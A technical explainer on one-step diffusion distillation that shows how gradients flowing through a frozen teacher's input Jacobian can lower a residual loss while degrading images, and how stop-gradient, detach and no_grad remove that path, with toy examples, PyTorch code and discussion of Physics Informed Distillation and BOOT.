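# Gradients through a frozen teacher: how a student exploits them and what stop-gradient does about it

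## Frozen teachers and the two routes by which a loss reaches the student

Knowledge distillation is the training of one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually pretrained, and its parameters stay frozen while training adjusts the student's. Engineers distil large networks into small ones that run on cheap hardware, and distil image generators to make them faster. In some forms of distillation, the teacher takes the student's output as its input, and an odd failure can occur. Tee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Informed Distillation for Diffusion Models*, let gradients flow back through a frozen teacher and reported distorted images alongside a low training loss.

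Freezing a teacher fixes its parameters, but the student can still change the teacher's input. The teacher gives different answers to different inputs, and if the software lets gradients flow through the teacher, gradient descent will push the input towards answers that lower the loss. This report uses "exploitation" to mean that the loss goes down because the student has found outputs on which the teacher's answer happens to fit, while true quality falls.

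### What goes into the teacher

The classic kind of distillation is immune. PyTorch's *Knowledge Distillation Tutorial*, written for users of the PyTorch software library, works with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and uses a deeper network to improve the accuracy of a lighter one. Write $u$ for a photograph, $S_\theta$ for a student with parameters $\theta$, and $D$ for the teacher. In its simplest form the loss is

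$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12 \,\| S_\theta(u) - D(u) \|^2 .$$

The photograph comes from a dataset, so neither it nor $D(u)$ depends on $\theta$. We could compute $D(u)$ once and save it to disk. No gradient can reach the student through the teacher, however the code is written, so training can lower this loss only by changing the student's output.

Now suppose the student produces an image $x(\theta)$, the teacher takes that image as its input, and the loss compares the teacher's output $D(x(\theta))$ with another quantity $A(\theta)$ that the student computes. The target is no longer constant, because every update to the student changes the image and therefore the teacher's output. The loss now depends on $\theta$ through both $A(\theta)$ and $D(x(\theta))$.

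Why would anyone set up training this way? Mostly because of diffusion models, which make good images slowly.

### Diffusion models, and the wish for a single step

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it gradually. It does this with a denoiser $D(x,t)$, a network that takes a noisy image $x$ and a noise level $t$ and estimates the clean image. Training adds random noise of standard deviation $t$ to a real image $x_0$ and penalises the squared error of the network's reconstruction. The same noisy image could have come from many clean ones, and the estimate that minimises the expected squared error is their average, the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]$. When there is a lot of noise, this average is blurry. *The paradox of diffusion distillation*, a technical essay, uses this to explain why sampling takes so many steps.

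The denoiser also determines the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images with respect to the image. The score points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and for noise of level $t$ it equals

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = \frac{D(x,t) - x}{t^2}.$$

Song and colleagues proved in 2021 that the noising process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow differential equation, which carries the same distribution of images at every noise level. In the form that Tee and colleagues use, with a trained denoiser in place of the ideal one, it reads

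$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x - D(x,t)}{t}.$$

To generate an image, one draws pure noise at $t = 80$ and follows the equation down to $t = 0.002$. Each noise pattern leads to exactly one image.

A computer solves such an equation in steps. If a step lowers the noise level by $\Delta$, the simplest rule replaces $x$ by $(1 - \Delta/t)\,x + (\Delta/t)\,D(x,t)$, which moves the image a fraction $\Delta/t$ of the way towards the current clean estimate. A single step with $\Delta = t$ would give the estimate, which at the start of sampling is the blur. So samplers take small steps and re-evaluate the denoiser at each one.

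The standard measure of what one loses by taking fewer steps is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. One runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through a pretrained image classifier called Inception, records the internal features, and summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

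$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. FID measures a whole collection of images, so it is a weak measure of any one of them, but a generator that distorts most of its images will score badly. In the CIFAR-10 results that Tee and colleagues collected, the DDIM sampler reached an FID of 4.67 with 50 network evaluations and 13.36 with 10. EDM, the diffusion model they use as their teacher, reached 2.04 with 36.

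One-step distillation aims to turn noise into an image in one evaluation. The direct approach is to run the teacher's full sampling procedure many times, store the pairs of noise and image, and train a student on them. This is classic distillation with stored targets again, so it is safe, but it takes a lot of compute because each training pair requires a full sampling run.

The cheaper idea is to let the student propose a point on the teacher's path and use the teacher to check it locally. In BOOT, one of the methods that *The paradox of diffusion distillation* describes, the student predicts a partly denoised image from the noise alone, the teacher takes one sampling step from there, and the loss asks the student's prediction for the next noise level to match the result. Physics Informed Distillation goes straight to the differential equation. Its student $x_\theta(z,t)$ takes a noise pattern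 $z$ and a time $t$, and is meant to return the point that the equation would have reached by then. Multiply the equation by $t$ and rearrange, and a correct student must satisfy

$$x_\theta(z,t) - t\,\frac{d x_\theta(z,t)}{dt} = D\big(x_\theta(z,t),\,t\big).$$

The student computes the left side, $A(\theta)$, without the teacher. The right side is the teacher's output on the student's image, and a residual loss penalises the difference between the two. The method needs no real images or stored samples, and it saves compute by calling the teacher only once per training example. The drawback is that the student now produces the teacher's input.

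### What backpropagation carries through a fixed network

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every student parameter, and backpropagation is the standard way to compute it. The software records each operation during the forward pass. In the backward pass, it goes through this record from the loss towards the parameters, applying the chain rule at each operation.

For a network $y = f(x)$ with many inputs and outputs, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is a matrix, the input Jacobian $J$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial y_i / \partial x_j$, how much output $i$ changes per unit of change in input $j$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a denoiser for these images has an input Jacobian with about 9.4 million entries, which differ from one image to the next. Backpropagation multiplies by $J^\top$ without building the whole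 matrix. Given the gradient $v$ of the loss with respect to the network's output, it computes $J^\top v$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. PyTorch's engine works this way, as the library's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) explains.

At each layer, the backward pass can compute two kinds of derivative, one for the layer's weights and one for its input. Freezing a network removes the need for the weight derivatives, because the weights will not be updated. The backward pass can still compute the input derivatives, and any upstream component still in training can use them.

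Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, show that a frozen network can still pass gradients to its input. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) takes a pretrained classifier of handwritten digits and never updates it. The code backpropagates the classifier's loss to the pixels, then shifts each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The classifier is right on 99.1 per cent of unaltered digits. With shifts of 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, it is right on 14.1 per cent, though a person can still read the digits. A student lowers a loss rather than raising it, but it can also get its direction from the input Jacobian of a frozen network.

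### The two paths

Take the general loss with a frozen teacher and call the mismatch $r$:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\|r\|^2, \qquad r = A(\theta) - D(x(\theta)).$$

A small change $d\theta$ in the parameters changes $r$ in two ways. It changes $A$ by $\frac{dA}{d\theta}\,d\theta$. It also changes the student's image by $\frac{dx}{d\theta}\,d\theta$, and the teacher turns this into a change of $J_D(x)\,\frac{dx}{d\theta}\,d\theta$ in its answer, where $J_D(x)$ is the teacher's input Jacobian at that image. The change in the loss is $r^\top dr$, and collecting the factors of $d\theta$ gives the gradient:

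$$\nabla_\theta L = \underbrace{\left(\frac{dA}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} r}_{\text{student path}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(\frac{dx}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} J_D(x)^\top r}_{\text{teacher path}} .$$

The teacher's parameters appear nowhere among the variables of differentiation. Its Jacobian appears anyway, as a factor.

Descent along the student path moves $A$ towards the teacher's answer, which is what people mean by learning from a teacher. Descent along the teacher path holds $A$ fixed and moves the image $x$ along $J_D(x)^\top r$, which to first order shifts the teacher's answer by a multiple of $J_D J_D^\top r$. The inner product of that shift with $r$ is $\|J_D^\top r\|^2$, which is never negative, so the image changes to bring the teacher's answer closer to what the student had already computed. Neither update necessarily makes the image look better, but the student path at least keeps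 the teacher's answer fixed as a target during the step.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose an "image" is a single number and the real data contain only $-1$ and $+1$, equally often. At noise level $t = 0.5$ the ideal denoiser is $D(x) = \tanh(4x)$, which is nearly $+1$ for clearly positive inputs, nearly $-1$ for clearly negative ones, and in between for ambiguous ones. The student has one parameter, which is also its output, $x = \theta$. Its loss, $L = \frac12(\theta - D(\theta))^2$, is zero when the denoiser leaves the output unchanged. This simplifies the residual loss above by dropping the time derivative, but it keeps both paths.

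When $\theta$ starts at $0.1$, the teacher outputs $0.380$, so $r = -0.280$. The student path contributes $-0.280$ to the gradient, and on its own it would move $\theta$ up towards $0.380$ and eventually to about $0.999$, practically a real data point. But the slope of the denoiser at $0.1$ is $3.42$, so the teacher path contributes $3.42 \times 0.280 = +0.958$. The total gradient is $+0.678$, so gradient descent moves $\theta$ down to $0$ instead.

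At $\theta = 0$ the denoiser returns $0$ and the loss is exactly zero, even though $0$ is the average of the two data points and resembles neither. The loss function is the same whether both paths are open or only the student path is, but the updates lead to different places. With both paths open, small descent steps from any start between $0$ and about $0.33$ end at $0$. With the student path alone, every positive start ends near $+1$.

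### What stop-gradient does

The usual remedy is to delete the teacher path with an operation called stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define it by its behaviour in the two passes: in the forward pass it returns its argument unchanged, and in the backward pass it returns a gradient of zero. They also give a way of reading it that avoids any reference to software. Label every occurrence of the parameters outside a stop-gradient $\Theta_1$ and every occurrence inside one $\Theta_2$, set both equal to $\theta$ to compute the loss, but differentiate with respect to $\Theta_1$ only. In the loss

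$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12 \,\big\|A(\theta) - \mathrm{sg}\big(D(x(\theta))\big)\big\|^2$$

the parameters inside $A$ carry the label $\Theta_1$ and those inside the teacher's input carry $\Theta_2$. The update that results is exactly the student path. In general this is a semi-gradient and need not be the gradient of any loss.

Even with stop-gradient, the teacher evaluates the student's latest image at every step, so its output still changes as the student changes, unlike in the classic case. Stop-gradient only removes this dependence from the gradient used to update the student.

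Methods published this year still rely on stop-gradient. Dedek and Yamada (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Time Reparameterization for Flow-Map Distillation*, train a flow map, a network that jumps directly from one time to another along the teacher's trajectories. Their loss compares the student's rate of change with the teacher's velocity at the student's output, and they put a stop-gradient around that velocity to avoid backpropagating through the teacher's Jacobian. They note separately that the teacher's parameters are fixed throughout. They also found the stop-gradient important for training stability. Instability differs from exploitation because an unstable run fails to settle, while a student that exploits the teacher can still settle on a low loss. Both differ from collapse, in which a network gives the same output for every input.

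### Freezing and stopping in code

Freezing the teacher does not do all this by itself. The PyTorch code below runs the one-dimensional example and computes the student's gradient four times.

```python
import torch

w = torch.tensor(4.0, requires_grad=False)     # teacher's parameter, frozen
theta = torch.tensor(0.1, requires_grad=True)  # student's parameter, trained

def teacher(x):
    return torch.tanh(w * x)

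def untracked(x):
    with torch.no_grad():
        return teacher(x)

def student_gradient(answer):
    x = 1.0 * theta                            # the student's output
    loss = 0.5 * (x - answer(x)) ** 2
    return torch.autograd.grad(loss, theta)[0].item()

student_gradient(teacher)                        # +0.678  frozen only
student_gradient(lambda x: teacher(x).detach())  # -0.280  output detached
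student_gradient(lambda x: teacher(x.detach()))  # -0.280  input detached
student_gradient(untracked)                      # -0.280  no tracking
```

The first call only freezes the teacher, so gradients can still flow through the teacher path. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library records an operation if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. The student's output `x` requires one, so PyTorch records the teacher's operation on `x` even though the teacher's parameter `w` doesn't require a gradient.

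The same notes recommend freezing parameters for fine-tuning and say that computations on frozen parameters are then not recorded. This is true in ordinary fine-tuning, where the frozen layers are at the bottom of the network and take in photographs, which do not require gradients. It is no longer true when a trainable network feeds its output into the frozen one. A programmer who only freezes the teacher in this kind of distillation, as they would in fine-tuning, will leave the teacher path open and get no error message.

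The other three calls close it. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* says that `detach()` returns a tensor (an array of numbers) "detached from the current graph", where the graph is the record of operations. Applying it to the teacher's output cuts the path after the teacher, and applying it to the teacher's input cuts the path before. Both give the student the same gradient, but cutting after the teacher is less efficient because PyTorch still records the teacher's forward pass and never uses the record. When the cut comes before the teacher, the detached copy must go only to the teacher. If the code also computed $A$ from `x.detach()`, it would cut the student path too and leave no gradient to train on.

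The last form runs the teacher inside `no_grad`, a mode in which PyTorch does not record operations for backpropagation. PyTorch's *no_grad* states that results computed in this mode do not require gradients, even when their inputs do, and that the mode saves memory. In classic distillation, `no_grad` saves memory without changing the student's gradient. When the teacher's input comes from the student, `no_grad` also blocks the gradient that would reach the student through the teacher, which changes what the student learns.

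Calling `eval()` on the teacher changes how certain layers behave, such as dropout, but according to PyTorch's notes it does not disable gradients. Inference mode, a stricter version of `no_grad`, is a poor choice here because the teacher's outputs could not then be used in a computation that autograd records, such as the student's loss.

`detach()` and `no_grad` also differ in forward-mode differentiation, which propagates derivatives from inputs to outputs and can be used to compute a student's rate of change in time. `detach()` removes forward-mode derivatives as well as reverse-mode ones, but `no_grad` leaves forward-mode derivatives in place. In the JAX library, `jax.lax.stop_gradient` blocks both modes, according to its reference page.

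The *Higher-order derivatives* chapter of the JAX manual contains a worked example in which the target comes from the model being trained rather than a frozen teacher. The model estimates the long-run reward of a state, and its target is the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. Differentiating through the target gives the update $(-1.2,\ 1.2,\ -1.2)$ for the model's three parameters. With `stop_gradient` around the target, the update is $(1.2,\ 2.4,\ -1.2)$, which is the correct update under the learning rule. The two updates move the first parameter in opposite directions, as happened with $\theta$ in the two-point example.

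## Physics Informed Distillation, where the distorted images were reported

The two-point student has one parameter and outputs one number, but Physics Informed Distillation (Tee et al., June 2024) compares training with and without stop-gradient on a real image generator. The paper presents a method for fast sampling, and stop-gradient appears only as one operation in the algorithm and in a one-paragraph ablation, an experiment that removes a component to see what difference it makes.

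### Solving the teacher's equation with a network

The method borrows from physics-informed neural networks, which Raissi and colleagues described in 2019. Suppose that an equation $dx/dt = u(x,t)$ governs some system, and that we know its state at time $T$. A conventional solver starts from that state and advances in small steps. A physics-informed network represents the whole solution as a function $x_\theta(t)$, and training penalises the residual at many sampled times:

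$$L(\theta) = \left\| \frac{dx_\theta(t)}{dt} - u\big(x_\theta(t),t\big) \right\|^2 .$$

Nobody has to solve the equation beforehand to produce training data. If the equation has only one solution for a given starting state, a network that starts there and has zero residual at every time is that solution.

In physics, $u$ is usually a known formula. The standard loss has no stop-gradient around $u$, so gradients flow through it as well as through the derivative. This is reasonable when the formula holds for any state the network might output. In distillation, $u$ contains the teacher, a neural network fitted to noisy photographs, whose output on other kinds of image may be poor.

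The student $x_\theta(z,t)$ has to represent a separate trajectory for every noise pattern $z$. Each trajectory must start at its own noise, so that $x_\theta(z,T) = z$ with $T = 80$. Some physics-informed networks learn such a condition through an extra penalty. Tee and colleagues build it into the student with a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output:

$$x_\theta(z,t) = \frac{t}{T}\,z + \frac{T-t}{T}\,X_\theta(z,t).$$

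Here $X_\theta$ is the trainable network. At $t = T$ the second term vanishes and the student returns $z$, whatever its weights. Near $t = 0$ the first term almost vanishes and the student essentially returns the output of $X_\theta$. Adding all of $z$ at every time would also satisfy the starting condition, but the network would then have to subtract noise with a standard deviation of 80 to leave pixel values between $-1$ and $1$.

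The teacher's differential equation divides by $t$, which goes down to 0.002. At that value, the division multiplies any error in the denoiser's estimate by 500, and squaring raises the factor to 250,000. The rearranged equation given earlier, with the teacher's clean estimate alone on one side, avoids this amplification.

### One training step

The loss still needs the student's rate of change in time. Automatic differentiation can supply it exactly, but forward-mode derivatives can be expensive and some software packages lack them. Tee and colleagues use a finite difference. They divide the time range into 250 steps and take the slope between two neighbouring points on the student's trajectory. Write $x_i$ for $x_\theta(z,t_i)$, and let $t_{i+1}$ be the next, slightly lower noise level. The loss is

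$$L_{\mathrm{PID}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,z}\left[\, d\!\left( x_i - t_i\,\frac{x_i - x_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}},\ \ \mathrm{sg}\big(D(x_i,t_i)\big) \right)\right],$$

where $d$ is a distance between two images.

The student starts with a copy of the teacher's weights. In each iteration, the program picks a time index $i$ at random and draws a noise pattern $z$ with standard deviation 80. It runs the student at $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$ and computes the slope. Then it gives $x_i$ to the teacher and applies stop-gradient to the output. It measures the distance between that output and the student's side of the loss, and updates the student's weights to reduce that distance. On CIFAR-10, training used batches of 512 noise patterns on eight GPUs. After training, one evaluation of $x_\theta(z, 0.002)$ produces an image.

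Tee and colleagues set $d$ to LPIPS, which compares the internal features that a pretrained classifier computes for two images. LPIPS is therefore a second frozen network, and gradients do pass through this one to the student.

If the loss is exactly zero, the two arguments of $d$ are equal. Solving for the later point, with $\Delta = t_i - t_{i+1}$, gives

$$x_{i+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{t_i}\right) x_i + \frac{\Delta}{t_i}\, D(x_i,t_i).$$

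This is Euler's method, the simple sampling rule described earlier. A student with zero loss would reproduce in one evaluation what the teacher generates in 250 Euler steps. Tee and colleagues prove that such a student's distance from the exact trajectory is at most proportional to the largest step, provided the teacher's output changes at a bounded rate with its input. They give no bound for a student whose loss is small but not zero.

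In practice, training does not reduce a student's residuals to zero. For CIFAR-10, Tee and colleagues list an FID of 2.10 for the EDM teacher sampled with 250 Euler steps and 3.92 for their one-step student. The teacher's best FID is 2.04, so using a finite number of steps explains very little of the student's shortfall. Most of it must come from the residuals that remain after training.

The finite difference also determines how the two gradient paths affect the student. With $t_i = 1$ and $t_{i+1} = 0.96$, the student's side of the loss becomes $25x_{i+1} - 24x_i$. For a squared-error loss with mismatch $r$, the gradient is $25r$ at the later point and $-24r$ at the earlier one. One network produces both points from nearly identical inputs, so an update tends to move them together. The gradient for this shared shift is only $25r - 24r = r$. Without stop-gradient, the earlier point also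 receives $-J^\top r$, where $J$ is the teacher's input Jacobian, and the gradient for the shared shift becomes $r - J^\top r$. The arithmetic is the same in the two-point example, where $J$ was 3.42, large enough to reverse the direction of the update.

### Results

The student's FID of 3.92 on CIFAR-10 was close to the best one-step scores that Tee and colleagues collected, which were 3.55 for a consistency model and 3.78 for DSNO, a method that first has to generate a synthetic dataset. The student did less well on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, where it scored 9.49 at 64 by 64 pixels, against 6.20 for the consistency model and 2.44 for the teacher. Tee and colleagues measured the ImageNet training time as 197 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, compared with 144 hours for consistency models.

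These numbers are from 2024. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, *Flow Map Distillation Without Data* (Tong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-step FID of 1.45 without using any images for distillation. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.04 on the same benchmark with a simpler method that trains only the student.

### The run without stop-gradient

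Tee and colleagues say they stop the gradient on the target side because this is common practice in self-supervised learning, where the target also depends on the student's own output.

Physics Informed Distillation also reports a CIFAR-10 run with the same settings but no stop-gradient, which made FID worse. The paper shows sample images from both runs beside the FID curves. It hypothesizes that updating the student through the teacher acts like an adversarial attack on the teacher, producing highly distorted samples with a low residual loss. The gradient here changes the student's weights rather than the pixels of one image, so a distortion that lowers the loss could spread to every image the student makes.

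This experiment shows that stop-gradient improved FID in this method. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Tee and colleagues state no final FID for the run without it. The FID axis in their chart for this comparison ends at 20, while the axis in their automatic-differentiation chart goes up to 400, which suggests a much milder loss of quality here. The comparison covers about 200,000 iterations, whereas another of their charts, which compares distance measures, covers about 750,000, so we can't tell where the two runs would have ended up.

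A more serious gap is that Physics Informed Distillation reports no loss values for either run. The FID curves show the drop in quality, but the only evidence that the loss was low is the paper's statement about the distorted samples. Loss curves for both runs, ideally computed on the same noise patterns, would have made the case for exploitation much stronger.

Physics Informed Distillation also did not test the attack hypothesis against other explanations. Both runs used the same settings, so the learning rate may have suited training with stop-gradient better than training without it. Gradients that pass through the teacher's Jacobian might also be erratic enough to slow learning, which would be instability rather than exploitation. And a student can converge to a bad output without exploiting any flaw in its teacher, as the two-point student did with an ideal denoiser.

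One could check for an attack by running the distorted images through a second denoiser, trained separately on the same photographs. If the student exploited errors specific to its own teacher, the residual should be low under that teacher and noticeably higher under the second. A low residual under both would be ambiguous, because adversarial examples often work on more than one network.

### Other changes that spoiled the images

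Tee and colleagues varied several other parts of the method on CIFAR-10.

| Change | FID | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | Main result |
| Central difference for the slope | 3.68 | Slightly better, at the same cost |
| Squared error in place of LPIPS | 5.85 | Slower, and worse at convergence |
| Student with a quarter of the parameters | 8.29 | Decent images |
| Student with random initial weights | No figure in the text | Settled on a worse solution |
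| Automatic differentiation for the slope | No figure in the text | Unrealistic images with high contrast |
| No stop-gradient | No figure in the text | Worse FID and distorted images |

The automatic-differentiation run used the same settings as the main experiment except for how the derivative was computed, so it kept the stop-gradient. The student still converged to unrealistic images. Such images alone therefore don't show that gradients through the teacher caused them.

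To explain why an exact derivative would do worse than an approximate one, Tee and colleagues cite earlier work on physics-informed networks by Chiu and colleagues, who found that automatic differentiation can lead to unphysical solutions. Their intuition is that a finite difference stabilises the loss by involving neighbouring points.

This could happen because the exact loss at a sampled time involves only the student's image $x$ and its slope at that time. For any image, the slope $(x - D(x,t))/t$ makes the residual zero. If the times always come from a fixed grid, a flexible enough student could output arbitrary images at the grid times and give each one the right slope, leaving all the inconsistency between grid times, where the loss is not evaluated. A finite difference rules this out because it computes the slope from the student's image at the next grid time, which ties each image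 to its neighbour. The skip connection ties the first image to $z$. It is unknown whether the student in the experiment exploited the exact loss this way, since the paper reports no loss values for that run either.

Tee and colleagues found that a student starting from random weights reached a worse solution than one starting as a copy of the teacher, which can already remove noise. Their small student started from random weights, so its FID of 8.29 reflects both its smaller size and its starting weights.

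We learn less about exploitation from the other changes. LPIPS is less sensitive than squared error to small pixel differences, and Tee and colleagues think this frees the student to work on visible ones. Like LPIPS, FID uses features from a pretrained classifier, so it may favour a student trained with LPIPS. The central difference improved FID by 0.24, or about 6 per cent, which is more than the variation of about 2 per cent between repeated FID measurements. Using more time steps helped up to about 250, after which the improvement levelled off.

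### BOOT, a year earlier

A closely related method, *BOOT* (Gu, Zhai and colleagues, June 2023), had already trained a student on the teacher's equation without data. A partly denoised image is a mixture $x_t = \alpha_t y_t + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $y_t$ is the signal and $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. The student in Physics Informed Distillation outputs the whole mixture, while BOOT's student predicts only the signal. Neural networks have trouble producing images with exactly the right amount of noise, and the signal is smoother and easier to learn.

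The signal follows its own differential equation, in which it moves steadily towards the teacher's current clean estimate. For a step of size $\delta$ from time $t$ to the less noisy time $s$, the loss is, up to a weighting,

$$\Big\| y_\theta(\epsilon,s) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\,y_\theta(\epsilon,t) + \delta\lambda'_t\,\big(D(\hat x_t,t) - y_\theta(\epsilon,t)\big)\big] \Big\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the noisy image rebuilt from the student's signal, and $\lambda'_t$ sets the speed of the movement.

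In BOOT, the stop-gradient covers the whole target, including the student's own prediction at time $t$. Only the less noisy prediction receives a gradient, so corrections pass from noisy times to clean ones. In Physics Informed Distillation, the stop-gradient covers only the teacher's output. The noisier point $x_i$ still receives a gradient through the slope, $-24r$ in the numerical example, and can move to reduce the mismatch. Even after blocking gradients through the teacher, one must still choose how much of the student to treat as constant. Gu and colleagues give training stability as their reason for using stop-gradient in BOOT, and do not mention attacks on the teacher in that explanation.

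In BOOT, the image at $t = T$ is pure noise and $\alpha_T$ is zero, so the signal could have any value without changing the image. A skip connection cannot set the right value, because the equation does not determine one. Gu and colleagues start at a slightly lower noise level and add a boundary loss, which trains the student's first prediction to match the teacher's estimate from the noise. The teacher's input in this loss is random noise that does not depend on the student, so there is no gradient path through the teacher to block.

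Without the boundary loss, the student's outputs were equally sharp at all times, when they should have started as blurry averages. The images were over-saturated and unrealistic, with severe mode collapse, meaning the student produced only a small part of the teacher's variety. This is milder than collapse to a single output. The failure occurred with a stop-gradient around the entire target, so it is a second case of unrealistic images without any gradient through the teacher. It probably happened because the loss constrained how the signal changed but not where it started.

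Gu and colleagues also describe error accumulation. If the student is wrong at a noisy time, that error enters the next target. It can also produce an image unlike the teacher's training data, for which the teacher may return a misleading estimate. Stop-gradient cannot prevent this, because the teacher still has to evaluate whatever the student produces. To limit the accumulation, they compute the target with a more accurate solver and sample all times uniformly throughout training, which produced fewer artefacts than working gradually from noisy times to clean ones.

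The two methods are difficult to compare directly. Gu and colleagues report an FID of 16.3 for BOOT on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, using a teacher they trained themselves that scored 11.0 with 250 steps. Tee and colleagues list 12.3 for BOOT with the stronger EDM teacher, against 9.49 for their own student.

In later work with this kind of residual loss, Tong and colleagues train a student from noise alone to match the teacher's velocity at each point of the student's own trajectory. They put a stop-gradient around the full target, as BOOT does. They say that the choice to drop these gradients, both in their work and in earlier work, is mostly empirical, because training is faster, takes less compute and is often more stable without them.

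On its own, this objective levelled off at mediocre quality. The student's trajectory moved further from the teacher's as it approached the clean image, which Tong and colleagues attribute to accumulated error. In their smaller experiments, the best FID with the residual objective alone was 11.71. A second term, which corrects the overall distribution of the student's images, lowered it to 5.58. Fu and colleagues later ran the method with a larger teacher and found a similar gap, an FID of 14.5 without the correction and 4.13 with it.

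## Why a small residual does not guarantee a good image

Tee and colleagues were guessing at the cause of one result when they compared training through the teacher to an adversarial attack. The argument behind their guess applies to any loss that compares a student with a frozen network's response to the student's output.

### The argument

A residual loss measures how well the student and the teacher agree about the student's image, but it doesn't measure whether the image looks like a photograph.

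Agreement with the teacher is good evidence of quality only where the teacher is accurate. A denoiser is trained on noised photographs, so images that noising almost never produces have almost no effect on its weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with standard deviation $t$ moves it a distance of about $55t$, which is about 4,400 at $t = 80$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.002$. Near the clean end of a trajectory, then, even a small error in the student's output can take the image outside the region that the teacher's training data covered.

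The denoising loss also trains only the teacher's outputs, not its input Jacobian, and a function can be nearly right everywhere while its slope is badly wrong. Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026), in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, give the example of $x$ and $x + \varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their values never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by as much as 100.

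Descent along the teacher path follows this Jacobian, and over hundreds of thousands of updates it amounts to a search. The teacher's misleading outputs on a few rare images matter a lot when the gradient leads the student towards those images, though they would hardly matter if the student produced images at random.

A better teacher would help, because the limited training data and the unchecked Jacobian are faults of imperfect teachers. But even with a perfect teacher, the loss does not measure image quality and the gradient still pushes toward agreement.

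### What a small loss allows

The main objection to this argument is that, with the full residual loss, a student that starts from the right noise and has zero residual at every time must follow the teacher's trajectory exactly. Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2025) prove this in *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants* for flow maps distilled from a frozen teacher, provided the teacher's velocity does not push nearby points apart too fast. A student with zero loss therefore generates the teacher's images, whether or not gradients passed through the teacher during training.

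The objection is correct, and it rules out the simplest form of exploitation, a useless student with a perfect score. But training stops at a small loss, never at zero. What we need to know is how wrong a student with a small loss can be. For the same kind of distillation, Boffi and colleagues prove the bound

$$W_2^2 \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(1 + 2\int_0^1 |C_t|\,dt\Big)\, L .$$

Here $L$ is the residual loss, and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the student's images and the teacher's. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance the images in one collection would have to move to turn it into the other. The constant $C_t$ limits how fast neighbouring trajectories of the teacher can separate at time $t$. It appears in an exponent because, under the teacher's equation, the gap between the right trajectory and one with an early mistake can keep growing in proportion to its own size.

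Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2025), in *How to build a consistency model*, give a similar bound for training without a pretrained teacher, where one network learns both the velocity and the flow map:

$$W_2^2 \;\le\; 4\,e^{1+2L}\,\varepsilon .$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the upper limit on the total loss, and $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the learned velocity, the largest factor by which a change in the image can change the velocity. If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound on the squared distance is 0.008 with $L = 1$ and about 24 with $L = 5$. If the data are the two points $-1$ and $+1$ and the student's outputs stay between them, the squared distance cannot exceed 2, so a bound of 24 gives no information. For images, distances and losses both add up over thousands of pixels, so the numbers need rescaling, but the factor connecting them is the same.

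The constant can be large in practice. For the two-point data, the slope of the ideal denoiser at the midpoint is $1/t^2$, which is 4 at $t = 0.5$ and 100 at $t = 0.1$. Two trajectories that start close together on either side of the midpoint end at opposite data points, so they have to separate fast. The same will happen wherever real data have distinct clusters. Tee and colleagues cite 2023 work by Yang and colleagues, which found that the Lipschitz constants of diffusion models tend towards infinity as the noise level approaches zero.

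A large bound does not prove a large error. A method with a small bound can also perform poorly, because the bound limits the error at a given loss but does not show how low training will get the loss. Boffi and colleagues also study a loss they call Eulerian, which penalises changes in the predicted endpoint as the starting point moves along the teacher's trajectory. The teacher's input is then noised data rather than student output, and the squared distance is at most $e$ times the loss, with no Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10 with two-step sampling, the student trained this way had an FID of 48.32, while the student trained with the weaker guarantee reached 7.13. They think the Eulerian loss was harder to minimise because it includes the student's own spatial derivatives.

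### Exploiting an ideal denoiser

To see what the search can do when the teacher has no flaws, return to the two-point example and raise the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.5, so that the ideal denoiser becomes $D(x) = \tanh(2x)$. The illustration again leaves out the time-derivative term, and the loss is

$$L(x) = \tfrac12\big(x - D(x)\big)^2 .$$

This loss is zero at about $+0.957$ and $-0.957$, which are close to the data, and also at $0$, midway between the two data points. The table gives the gradient at three starting points. Descent moves $x$ in the direction opposite to the gradient.

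| Start | $D(x)$ | Gradient through the teacher | Ends at | Gradient with stop-gradient | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | +0.090 | 0 | −0.097 | 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 0.537 | +0.100 | 0 | −0.237 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 | 0.834 | −0.091 | 0.957 | −0.234 | 0.957 |

With the full gradient and small steps, every starting point with absolute value below 0.4407 ends at 0. The denoiser's slope is 1 at that threshold and steeper closer to 0, so the teacher path contributes more to the gradient there than the student path.

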